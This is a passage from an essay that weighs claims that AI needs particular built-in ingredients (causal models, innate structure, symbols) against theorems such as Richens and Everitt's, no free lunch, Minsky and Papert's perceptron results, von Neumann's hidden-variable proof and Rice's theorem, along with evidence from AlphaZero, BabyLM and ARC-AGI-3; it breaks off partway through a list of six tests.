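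Debugging software is a better test in some ways, because a program that someone wrote this morning is a causal system that no document describes. To find out why it crashes, an AI agent changes one line, runs the program again and compares the results, which is an intervention. It may also have to work out whether the crash would have happened without an earlier change, which is a counterfactual. Agents now do this routinely, and they could not do it if they were limited to associations. Many bugs resemble ones in the training data, though, so agents may still do much worse on systems that work in unfamiliar ways.

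The evidence therefore refutes the claim that a machine can answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals only if its designers build in a causal model. Whether human-level intelligence requires a built-in causal model is still open, but the claim that it does has lost its main support, because step 3 of the argument is false for machines that learn from text or from their own experiments. Pearl's warning remains correct for a machine that has only a table of measurements. A system that learned only from the imaginary hospital's records, with no information about how the doctors chose their patients, could easily recommend a drug that kills people.

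### Robust agents must have a causal model

A weaker version of Pearl's claim is that an intelligent machine must have a causal model, wherever it came from. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved something close to this. Their theorem is about an agent that makes a decision and receives a score, and it makes four main assumptions:

- The environment has a causal structure, and the list of variables includes every common cause. The agent doesn't have to observe them all.
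- The agent's decision affects its score but not the parts of the environment that determine the score. Diagnosing a patient can fit this description, but steering a car does not.
- The best decision depends on how likely different states of the environment are. Otherwise the agent could do well without knowing anything.
- The agent still does well after any of a large set of changes to the environment. Someone may force a variable to take some value, shift all its values, or pick between such changes by lottery. The agent knows what the change is but gets no chance to retrain.

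"Doing well" means low regret, which is how far the agent's average score falls below the best possible average. If its regret is always zero, then for almost all tasks of this kind its decisions reveal the complete causal diagram, with all the probabilities, for every variable that influences the score. If its regret is never more than a small amount δ, its decisions reveal an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ.

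The core of the proof is a method for inferring causal facts from an agent's choices, and it works on the two coin models. The agent must bet on Y without seeing either variable. A correct bet on 1 earns three points, and a correct bet on 0 earns one. We announce a lottery in which someone will force X to be 1 with probability q and will otherwise force Y to be 0.

Let p be the probability that Y is 1 when someone forces X to be 1, which the table of data does not determine. The chance that Y is 1 is qp. A bet on 1 earns 3qp points on average and a bet on 0 earns 1 − qp, so the best choice switches from 0 to 1 when q reaches 1/(4p). A perfect agent switches at q = 0.25 in the copying model, where p is 1, and at q = 0.5 in the hidden-coin model, where p is 0.5. We can raise q gradually, see where the agent switches and calculate p. An agent that had seen only the table could not know where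 to switch.

The full proof repeats this for each variable, holding the others fixed, to show which variables respond to which. Richens and Everitt also ran the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments and found it could recover their causal structure.

The coin example also shows why the agent's regret has to be low. If its regret can be as high as 0.1 points, it will switch at a q between 0.225 and 0.275 in the copying model and between 0.45 and 0.55 in the hidden-coin model, so we can still tell which model it is in. But if its regret can be as high as a third of a point, it could switch at q = 1/3 in both. We then couldn't tell from its bets whether X affects Y, and the agent wouldn't need to know this to keep its regret within that limit.

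The theorem applies to agents of any architecture, however they were trained, so it doesn't support the claim that somebody has to build in the causal model. The agent can learn it instead. The theorem guarantees that the agent has the information in a causal model, but the model doesn't have to be explicit. Suppose a delivery robot always takes the best route, whichever roads are closed. We could draw a map of the city by asking the robot for routes under enough different closures, even if nothing inside it looks like a map.

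The theorem also doesn't show that human-level intelligence requires a complete causal model. People adapt to many changes but not to every possible change in every relevant variable, and their mistakes often lead to more than a small loss. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would still have to learn some causal facts, but the theorem doesn't establish which ones.

The paper compares its result to an older one, the "good regulator theorem" of 1970. In that theorem, a "model" can be a rule that takes the same action in every situation. The theorem therefore proves much less than the claim people often cite it for, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system.

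### What a general agent must know

The follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), examines what an agent must know to pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. It defines a world model as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent can see the environment's whole state and get from any state to any other. The agent must also achieve goals of up to n steps at a rate at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

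They prove that anyone who can question such an agent can recover each probability P with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). Suppose an action works half the time, and the agent reaches at least 90% of the best possible success rate. The error is then at most about 0.075 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and at most 0.024 if it can handle goals of 1,001 steps.

The proof again relies on where the agent switches between goals. For example, a robot has to try a sticky door 100 times. We let it choose between two goals, that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times, and its first move shows which one it chose. If the door opens on 70% of attempts, a good agent will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90, switching when k is close to 70.

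Richens and colleagues tested a version of this in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but they could still recover a fairly accurate world model from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that agents can only partly observe. Some proposals for proving that an AI system is safe need a world model, so extracting one from a capable agent would be useful.

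The theorem does not apply to every useful machine. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent judged only on the immediate result of its next action can perform perfectly without a world model. Brooks's robots, which reacted to what was in front of them, were closer to this kind of agent, so their success doesn't conflict with the theorem.

A world model of this kind contains less causal information than the 2024 theorem requires. Suppose a warning light and a buzzer in a factory always come on together. A robot can pursue any goal in that factory without knowing whether the light sets off the buzzer or a hidden sensor sets off both. The difference matters to the robot only if someone might disconnect the light.

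## The claim that learning requires innate structure

No set of examples determines what a learner should conclude about cases outside it. For example, a learner can't work out from a table of measurements alone which of two causal models produced it. A learner therefore has to favour some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well, and researchers call whatever makes it do so its inductive bias. Mathematicians have proved that every learner needs one. Some psychologists, linguists and AI researchers have made the much stronger claim that a learner must start with particular structure, such as a grasp of objects or grammar.

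### No free lunch

Suppose there are eight kinds of mushroom, because the cap can be red or brown, spotted or plain, and broad or narrow. A laboratory has tested six kinds. All three red ones were poisonous and all three brown ones were safe, which leaves one red kind and one brown kind untested. Their results could turn out in four ways:

| Untested red kind | Untested brown kind | Correct if we guess "red poisonous, brown safe" | Correct if we guess the opposite |
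|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous | Safe | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Safe | Safe | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Safe | Poisonous | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Both guesses average 50%, as does any other method, including tossing a coin. This is a small example of the "no free lunch" theorem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version that covers every learning algorithm. If there are k possible labels and every way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, the expected error rate on unseen inputs is (k − 1)/k, which is 50% for two labels and 90% for ten.

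The theorem depends on treating all four outcomes as equally likely. Anyone who believed that would think the six tests had revealed nothing about the other two kinds, and would have no more reason to avoid the red mushroom than the brown one.

The world seems to be more orderly than that. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that almost all long strings of 0s and 1s are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the string can produce it. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs of at most n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 512 strings of n bits can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter. An average over all possible strings is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. If the data have a short description, a learner that prefers short descriptions can learn from them without knowing anything about mushrooms in advance.

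The theorem doesn't show which bias a learner needs or how strong it must be, and a general preference for simplicity is enough to meet its requirement for a bias.

### From children to machines

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to explain the grammar they end up with, which is known as the poverty of the stimulus argument. English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child who had heard only short sentences could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is". That rule would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children hardly ever make this mistake, although Chomsky thought they rarely hear the sentences that would rule it out. He concluded that they are born with a "language acquisition device".

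This argument has the same form as the mushroom problem. If what children hear fits two rules and they all choose the same one, they must have some bias towards it. The argument is sound as long as children rarely hear sentences that show which rule is right, but Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz disputed in 2002 that such sentences are rare. The argument also doesn't show that the bias is specific to language, and it doesn't apply to a machine trained on trillions of words, which will encounter those sentences many times.

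*Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) asks whether machines need innate structure too. Marcus describes cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate formats for representing information, innate knowledge, and experience. Animals don't rely on experience alone, since many can walk and avoid obstacles within moments of birth. He proposed ten candidates for building into AI, including representations of objects, operations over variables, causality, and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. He presented the list in a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, who replied that none of the ten needed to be innate.

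Marcus called it an open empirical question whether human-level AI requires innate structure. His main complaint was that hardly anyone was looking for it. People on both sides of the debate sometimes attribute a stronger claim to him.

Brenden Lake and three colleagues had suggested similar starting points in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), including an intuitive grasp of physics and of other people's minds, but they did not insist that these be innate. They were struck by how much practice machines needed. DeepMind's Atari-playing system trained on about 38 days of play per game, while the professional player it competed against practised each game for about two hours.

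### Removing human knowledge from Go

DeepMind came close to testing the claim directly when it built a series of four game-playing programs, each with less human knowledge than the last. All four combine a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. For a given position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who is winning. The search uses these estimates to explore possible moves and replies, returns most often to the sequences that seem best, and usually plays the move it has explored most.

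| Program | What the designers supplied, besides the network and tree search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | The rules, hand-designed features of positions, and about 30 million positions from strong human games | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | The rules and the symmetries of the board | Beat the version that had defeated Lee, 100–0 |
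| AlphaZero (2017) | The rules | Won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero; in 1,000 chess games against the leading program Stockfish, won 155 and lost 6 |
| MuZero (2019) | The legal moves in the current position and the outcome of each game | Matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a record on Atari games |

From AlphaGo Zero onwards, the programs learned these board games by playing against themselves. Training adjusted the network to predict both the moves the search had chosen and the eventual winner. The improved network made the search stronger, and the stronger search produced better training examples. MuZero also had to learn to predict the consequences of moves, because its search had no access to the rules.

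These results refute the claim that a machine needs human examples to play Go better than any person. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, was also much stronger than the earlier versions that learned from them, so human games were a poor guide to the best play.

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. Marcus objected that its designers had supplied the rules, the tree search and the board symmetries. They had also used convolution, which applies the same pattern detectors at every position so the network can recognise a pattern wherever it appears. He was right, and the search made the program much stronger. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and its network alone at 3,055, roughly the gap in chess between the world champion and a beginner.

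MuZero was a partial answer to Marcus, who had complained that AlphaZero couldn't learn the rules of a new game. He had also expected that a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more innate machinery than either kind of system had alone. MuZero played both with less built-in knowledge of board games than AlphaZero had. It kept the tree search, which the earlier Atari system had lacked, and added machinery for learning how a game works, though that machinery contained nothing about Go.

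Marcus also thought the programs supported a view he shares with Chomsky, that learning language requires innate machinery for representing trees. The programs are weak evidence for this, because a tree of possible chess moves has little in common with the tree of phrases in a sentence beyond its shape. Marcus thinks people probably learn to search through moves and replies. If so, humans are intelligent without having game-tree search built in.

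In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a transformer that reached grandmaster level at fast chess without searching during play. They trained it on positions evaluated by Stockfish, a chess engine that does search. The network therefore learned from the results of search, much as a language model can learn from the results of people's experiments.

Marcus is less convincing when he counts a network's number of layers and its learning rate as innate machinery. Every network has those, so the claim that learning needs innate machinery would add nothing to the no free lunch theorem. He saw the same problem in the opposing argument that evolution counts as learning, and wrote that we might then as well count rock formations as products of learning too.

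### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that building human knowledge into AI is usually a mistake in the long run. It helps at first, so researchers keep doing it, but progress eventually levels off. As computing gets cheaper, methods that can use more of it outperform this approach. One of the four fields he cites is speech recognition, where statistical methods in the 1970s beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. He recommends building in only general methods for discovering things, chiefly search and learning.

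Sutton and Marcus can both cite AlphaGo Zero because Sutton counts search as a general method and Marcus counts it as innate structure, and both descriptions are accurate. They disagree about whether designers should build in concepts such as objects and space. Sutton explicitly rejects doing so, but Go programs provide very little evidence either way.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who thought intelligence needed a body, replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that image recognition, a celebrated success of deep learning, relied on convolution, which people had designed. Without it, he thought, a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. He also argued that researchers still relied on human ingenuity, but now used it to design networks and assemble data. And he noted that people often need only a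 handful of examples to learn something, while a machine needs a huge number.

The prediction about training requirements turned out to be wrong. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained image-recognition transformers that had very little of the structure built into convolutional networks. After training on about 1.3 million images, these did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks. After training on about 300 million, they matched or beat the best convolutional networks and took less computation to train. The built-in structure had substituted for data, so it was valuable only while data was scarce.

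Brooks's point about ingenuity holds up better, since people still choose the architecture and write most of the text that language models learn from. But this doesn't support the claim that designers must build in concepts such as objects. Sutton's lesson also has limits. He generalises from a few fields in which researchers could keep adding computation, and in most of them data as well, so we can't infer from his lesson what to do when data runs out.

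### Learning from as little as a child

The claim that learning requires innate structure is strongest when the goal is to learn as much as a person does from as little data. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), developers typically train current language models on trillions of words. A child hears perhaps 100 million by the early teens, so the models get at least 10,000 times as many.

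Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge have competed to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that they may go through the text up to ten times and use as much computation as they like. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth round, which added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

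One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. A winner in 2024, GPT-BERT, got about 86% right after training on 100 million words and 81% after 10 million. Guessing would give 50%, and individual people score about 89%. But on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, the same models got only about 58% and 55%, where guessing also gives 50%.

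GPT-BERT's designers combined two ordinary training exercises, predicting the next word and filling in missing words, without building in a grammar. The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track also learned by filling in missing words, and its designers changed which words were missing as training went on. A general-purpose network can evidently learn a good deal of grammar from a child-sized amount of text. It learns much less about the world, but children have other ways to learn about that.

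The results on Chomsky's example are mixed. In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on transcripts of adults talking to children, then tested them on questions like the one about the barking dog. The networks' answers fitted the wrong rule better than the right one. The same year, Shikhar Murty and colleagues found that ordinary transformers trained on small artificial languages could learn the right rule if training continued long after they had mastered the training sentences. So a transformer can learn the right rule without built-in grammar, but it may need far more repetition than a child gets.

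BabyLM models are not blank slates either. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that when a model is trained on so little text, its inductive bias dominates the result. That bias comes from the model's architecture, training algorithm and starting weights. A good score therefore shows that one fairly general bias is enough to learn the grammar in the test, but it doesn't show how a learner without a suitable bias would do.

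The comparison with children is also rough. Children don't hear the same 100 million words ten times over, but they can see, touch things and ask questions. Only 39% of the text in the first BabyLM collections was developmentally plausible, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025). Nobody has built a machine that learns everything a child learns from a child's experience without more built-in structure, so whether this is possible is still an open question.

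### Core knowledge and the ARC tests

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by supplying enough data or built-in knowledge. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Comparing people and machines this way is fair only if they start with similar knowledge.

Chollet took that common starting point from research by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke on "core knowledge". *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) recounts that Spelke and Katherine Kinzler had proposed four basic systems, for objects, actions, numbers and space, and possibly a fifth for social life. Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only core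 knowledge, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says all people share and typically acquire before the age of four.

Chollet's argument implies that a solver must have core knowledge, but not that a designer must build it in. Systems with built-in knowledge did best at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By 2024 the best competition entry scored 53.5%, and the breakthrough was to continue training neural networks on the examples in each test puzzle.

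ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The designers excluded letters, numbers and familiar pictures, so that players need only ideas such as objects, containment, gravity and agents with goals. The score for each completed level is a typical person's number of actions divided by the machine's, squared. A machine that takes ten actions where a person takes two would get 4%. Later levels count for more, so a machine that completed only the first level of every five-level game, using three times as many actions as a person, would score 0.7% overall.

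| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | No score |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No score |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The adapted setup mainly gives the model a better memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the older history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without giving the model any information about them.

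Other setups supply structure from outside the model. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models identify the objects in a game, write its rules as a program and test the program against what happened. The models scored 99% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. Such help doesn't always carry over to other games. For example, one specially designed setup raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

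Astra's results are strong evidence that designers don't have to build in core knowledge for a machine to use it. OpenAI hasn't published the full design, but there is no sign that anyone gave the model a separate component for objects or goals. Astra also invented its own shorthand for each game's objects and rules. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating", since he had long argued for symbolic models of the world. He added that nobody knew how robust the ability was. The shorthand supports his view that such models are useful, but structured, algebraic representations were on his 2018 list of things to consider building in, and Astra seems to have learned them.

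We don't know what Astra learned them from. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, worries that developers can train models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not. Google's Gemini 3 once used the correct code numbers for the colours in an earlier ARC test, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or the code. If Astra practised on thousands of lookalike games, its score is weaker evidence of how well it handles something new. The private games differ from the public ones, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

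The scores also measure only how quickly a model learns a game after training. By that measure, Astra is more efficient than people. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more. But the measure doesn't count the enormous amount of data Astra had already trained on.

Small systems trained only on the puzzles come closer to testing what a machine can learn from little data. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles. CompressARC, which learns from one puzzle at a time by looking for the shortest description of it, solves roughly 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 with no other data, according to ARC Prize. Its preference for simplicity is enough to satisfy the no free lunch theorem, but its designers also built in some of the puzzles'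 symmetries, so swapping two colours throughout a puzzle makes no difference to how it learns. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with core knowledge built in and no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a harder set, for a few thousandths of a cent each. Built-in structure is clearly useful when data or money is short, but Astra scored much higher without it when it had plenty of both.

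## Impossibility proofs, and the tests a necessity claim should pass

The claims about symbols, bodies, fuzzy logic, causal models and innate structure all did badly on the tasks that people once offered as evidence for them. But some necessity claims are true, and mathematicians have proved them. One of the simplest is about the perceptron, an early kind of neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s.

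### What a single-layer perceptron cannot do

In the simplest case, a perceptron has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies them by the weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is greater than a threshold θ. Training can set the weights and the threshold to any numbers. If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, for example, the perceptron outputs "yes" only when both inputs are 1.

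Now suppose we want it to compute exclusive-or, which means answering "yes" when exactly one input is 1. The numbers would have to satisfy four conditions:

| Inputs | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | No | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 and 0 | Yes | w₁ > θ |
| 0 and 1 | Yes | w₂ > θ |
| 1 and 1 | No | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The first condition requires that θ is not negative, so 2θ is at least θ, and w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so more training data or a faster computer won't help.

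One extra unit solves the problem by switching on only when both inputs are 1 and then subtracting 2 from the total. With weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the totals for the four rows are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so every answer is correct. A network of such units needs something that combines the two inputs before the final total is computed. It works the same whether a designer adds it or training produces it.

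In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved similar results for larger machines, in which many small detectors each look at part of a picture and a weighted vote combines their findings. One theorem shows that such a machine can't always tell whether a long figure is all in one piece if no detector can see both ends. The proof is the exclusive-or proof again, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs. Suppose the figure starts out in two pieces, and changing either end alone would join them, but changing both would leave two pieces again. For the machine to classify the joined figures correctly, each change alone must raise the vote total above the threshold. Since no detector sees both ends, the effects of the two changes add up, so making both raises the total higher still, and the machine wrongly classes the figure as connected.

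The proof works only because the detectors have a limited view. A detector that could see the whole picture could do the entire job by itself. Minsky and Papert wrote, "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory." The restrictions let them prove something about every machine of this kind, including those nobody had built, but they also limited the theorem to that kind.

### The guess about larger networks

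Networks with several adjustable layers were one of those other kinds. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about them, but they mentioned "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this judgment the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That may be harsh, since they labelled it as intuition, but every current language model is a network with many layers.

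The guess was reasonable in 1969, because nobody had a good way to train more than one layer. Several groups had already given up on neural networks by then, partly for that reason. In the 1980s researchers showed that a method called backpropagation could adjust the weights in every layer. One of their small networks learned exclusive-or after 2,232 training cycles.

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, accepted that people had read *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were a dead end, but that it had shown "something much less than this". He then made another pessimistic guess, warning that networks "scale very badly". The new networks had solved only toy problems, he wrote, and no theory showed that they would still work at a realistic size. He was right that there was no such theory, but networks improved enormously as developers made them larger.

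Papert had good reason to distrust intuitions about what machines can't do. Even after he and Minsky had worked on perceptrons for years, they sometimes needed years more to prove one of their hunches or find that it was seriously flawed. He also noticed that old debates in psychology often depended on assertions of the form "starting with nothing but X, you can never get to Y". These are necessity claims, since they mean that Y requires something besides X. Papert thought the arguments for them were seldom close to conclusive by a mathematician's standards.

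### Von Neumann's proof and its premise

The perceptron theorem misled people who applied it to machines it didn't cover. A famous proof in physics shows how hard this mistake can be to notice.

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of different measurement results. Some physicists hoped that each particle had further properties, called hidden variables, that determined its results in advance, just as the order of a shuffled deck determines which card comes next. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that many people thought ruled this out. If they were right, any theory that made the same predictions as quantum mechanics had to include irreducible chance.

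Twenty years later the physicist David Bohm produced a counterexample. In his theory, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their movement. Results look random only because nobody knows exactly where the particles started. The theory makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics.

Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, trace the problem to one of von Neumann's four assumptions, which is that the average of A + B equals the average of A plus the average of B, even if nobody can measure A and B together.

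Electron spin shows what is wrong with this. In suitable units, measuring spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. Let A and B be the results along two perpendicular directions. Nobody can measure both at once, but quantum mechanics still defines a quantity A + B. Experimenters can find it by measuring spin halfway between the two directions and multiplying the result by √2, so it is always about +1.41 or −1.41. If they prepare electrons that always give +1.41 for A + B, then A and B each average about 0.71, and these averages add up to about 1.41.

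Suppose that hidden variables fix every result in advance. A group of electrons with identical hidden variables would then all give the same result for A, so the average of A is that result, and likewise for B. Von Neumann's assumption then requires the two results to add up to +1.41 or −1.41. But each result is +1 or −1, so their sum can only be −2, 0 or 2, and no such group can exist.

The reasoning is valid, but a hidden-variable theory doesn't have to satisfy the assumption within each group. It only has to give the right averages when electrons from different groups are mixed, as they are in the experiments that support quantum mechanics. Rosinger therefore calls the theorem mathematically correct but its assumption physically unreasonable in *What is wrong with von Neumann's theorem on "no hidden variables"*.

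The philosopher Grete Hermann pointed this out in 1935. According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), physicists almost completely ignored her and kept citing the proof until John Bell found the same flaw about thirty years later. Bell then proved a better theorem, which assumes only that averages add up for quantities that experimenters can measure together. He went on to question one of its premises, that the result of a measurement doesn't depend on what else someone measures at the same time.

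In *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, Dieks (2018) argues that von Neumann never claimed to exclude all hidden variables, only those that fit the mathematical structure of quantum mechanics. Bohm's theory doesn't fit it, because measurements in that theory don't generally reveal properties that the particles already had. Mermin and Schack think that von Neumann overlooked the weak assumption. Whoever is right about what he meant, the proof doesn't exclude Bohm's theory, because that theory doesn't satisfy its premises.

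Pearl's original argument about AI had a similar weakness. The mathematics was sound, but he assumed that learning machines only get data about associations, which is false of machines that read text.

### Rice's theorem

People sometimes cite Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem as proof that nobody can verify that a computer program is safe. The theorem is about properties of what programs do, rather than how their code looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

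To see why, suppose we had a checker that could tell, for every program, whether it ever prints the word "launch". We could then use it to find out whether any program P eventually stops. We would write a new program that runs P with its printing switched off and then prints "launch", and check that program instead. It prints the word exactly when P stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops, so the checker can't exist.

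The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but not a proof about a particular one. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never print "launch". The theorem also allows a checker that gives correct answers about many programs and gives no answer for the rest. Engineers can then write only programs that the checker can handle.

Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, but a real computer has a finite number of possible states. If it runs without new input, a checker could in principle follow it until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. This would take absurdly long for most programs, so verification may well be impractical for a large AI system. But Rice's theorem doesn't establish that, and someone would have to study the system to show it.

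### Proofs, experts and imagination

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) identifies other arguments about AI that prove less than they seem to. For example, Bruce Edmonds used the "no free lunch" theorems to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This does not rule out a machine that outperforms every person in every situation people will ever encounter.

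The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem makes AI impossible. For any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, there is a true statement that the system can't prove, and Lucas thought people could see that such statements are true but machines could not. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Lucas tacitly assumes a real program is an ideal reasoner that instantly derives everything its rules imply. It may be more like a person, who makes mistakes and copes with contradictions.

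Their general advice is to state a prediction in a form that could be proved false, make its hidden assumptions explicit and test it against evidence wherever possible. They applied this to five famous cases and found that expertise was a poor guide to who would be right. The researchers who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, were about as expert as anyone could be, but they were far too optimistic. They expected ten people to advance significantly on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI, but in 1965 he correctly predicted that the field would struggle with ambiguity and context.

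Dreyfus also made a necessity claim. He concluded that existing work was leading nowhere near intelligent machines, and that in the long run researchers would have to think about "non-digital automata". Digital computers now do most of what he thought was beyond them. Like Zadeh, he correctly identified the faults in the programs of his day but blamed a feature that later, successful programs shared.

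Armstrong and colleagues also found that predictors can be far too generous when they judge their own forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil commissioned reviews of the forecasts he had made in 1999 for 2009, and one review counted 102 out of 108 as correct. When nine volunteers assessed his forecasts, only 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". For the same reason, the defender of a necessity claim shouldn't be the one to decide whether a new system refutes or confirms it.

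The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggests why clever people mistake the limits of their imagination for limits on what is possible. Hobbes and Leibniz would never have asked what a million tiny gears could do if they spun millions of times a second. The idea wasn't contradictory, but they would have had no way to take it seriously. Dennett writes that philosophers are held back by "their sense of silliness" as much as by insight into logical necessity. In 1976, a proposal to make a competent programmer by training a network to predict trillions of words would have sounded just as silly. Nobody had an argument against it, but hardly anyone would have thought they needed one to dismiss it.

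### Scoring the five claims

| Ingredient | Refuted for | Still open for | Weaker version that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in symbol manipulation | Understanding language and writing programs | The full scope of human intelligence | Symbolic tools help, especially where every answer must be correct |
| A body or sensory contact | Language, programming and much of mathematics | The full scope of human intelligence | Skill with words does not automatically bring skill at seeing and handling things |
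| Fuzzy logic | Translation, summaries and conversation | The full scope of human intelligence | Fuzzy rules help with some control problems |
| A built-in causal model | Answering questions about interventions and counterfactuals | The full scope of human intelligence | An agent that adapts well enough to a wide range of changes must have learned the information in a causal model |
| Innate structure specific to the task | Learning much of English grammar | Learning all that a child learns from a child's experience | Every learner needs some inductive bias, and built-in structure can make up for scarce data |

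The table omits some versions that are too vague to score, such as the claim that a system trained only on text can't *really* understand it. The claims in the third column remain unrefuted mainly because no machine has yet reached the goal. The weaker versions are the most useful to developers because they help them decide when an ingredient is worth adding.

### Six tests

The arguments for these claims went wrong in a few recurring ways, which suggest six questions to ask about a new one.

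1. **Are the goal and the standard fixed?** The exclusive-or theorem has an exact goal, the right answer for all four pairs of inputs. "Human-level intelligence" is much looser, so defenders can always move on to whatever machines still do badly.
2. **Must the ingredient be built in?** Browning and LeCun could agree with Marcus that AI needs to manipulate symbols and still disagree about what to build. If a system can learn the ingredient or use it as a tool, the claim gives designers no reason to put it there themselves.
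3. **Does the argument exclude alternatives that nobody has tried?** The four inequalities cover every possible choice of weights. Newell and Simon, Fodor and Pylyshyn, and Zadeh all relied on the absence of a successful rival, which could be no more than a fact about the date.
4. **If there is a proof, do its premises hold of real systems?** A valid proof can still rest on a premise that the system in question doesn't satisfy, as von Neumann's did. It is worth checking each premise separately, since the weak one may look harmless.
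5. **Did the claim's defenders say beforehand what would refute it?** Zadeh came close when he named summarising a book as something that traditional techniques would not achieve. Almost nothing could refute Rosenbloom's claim about hybrid symbols.
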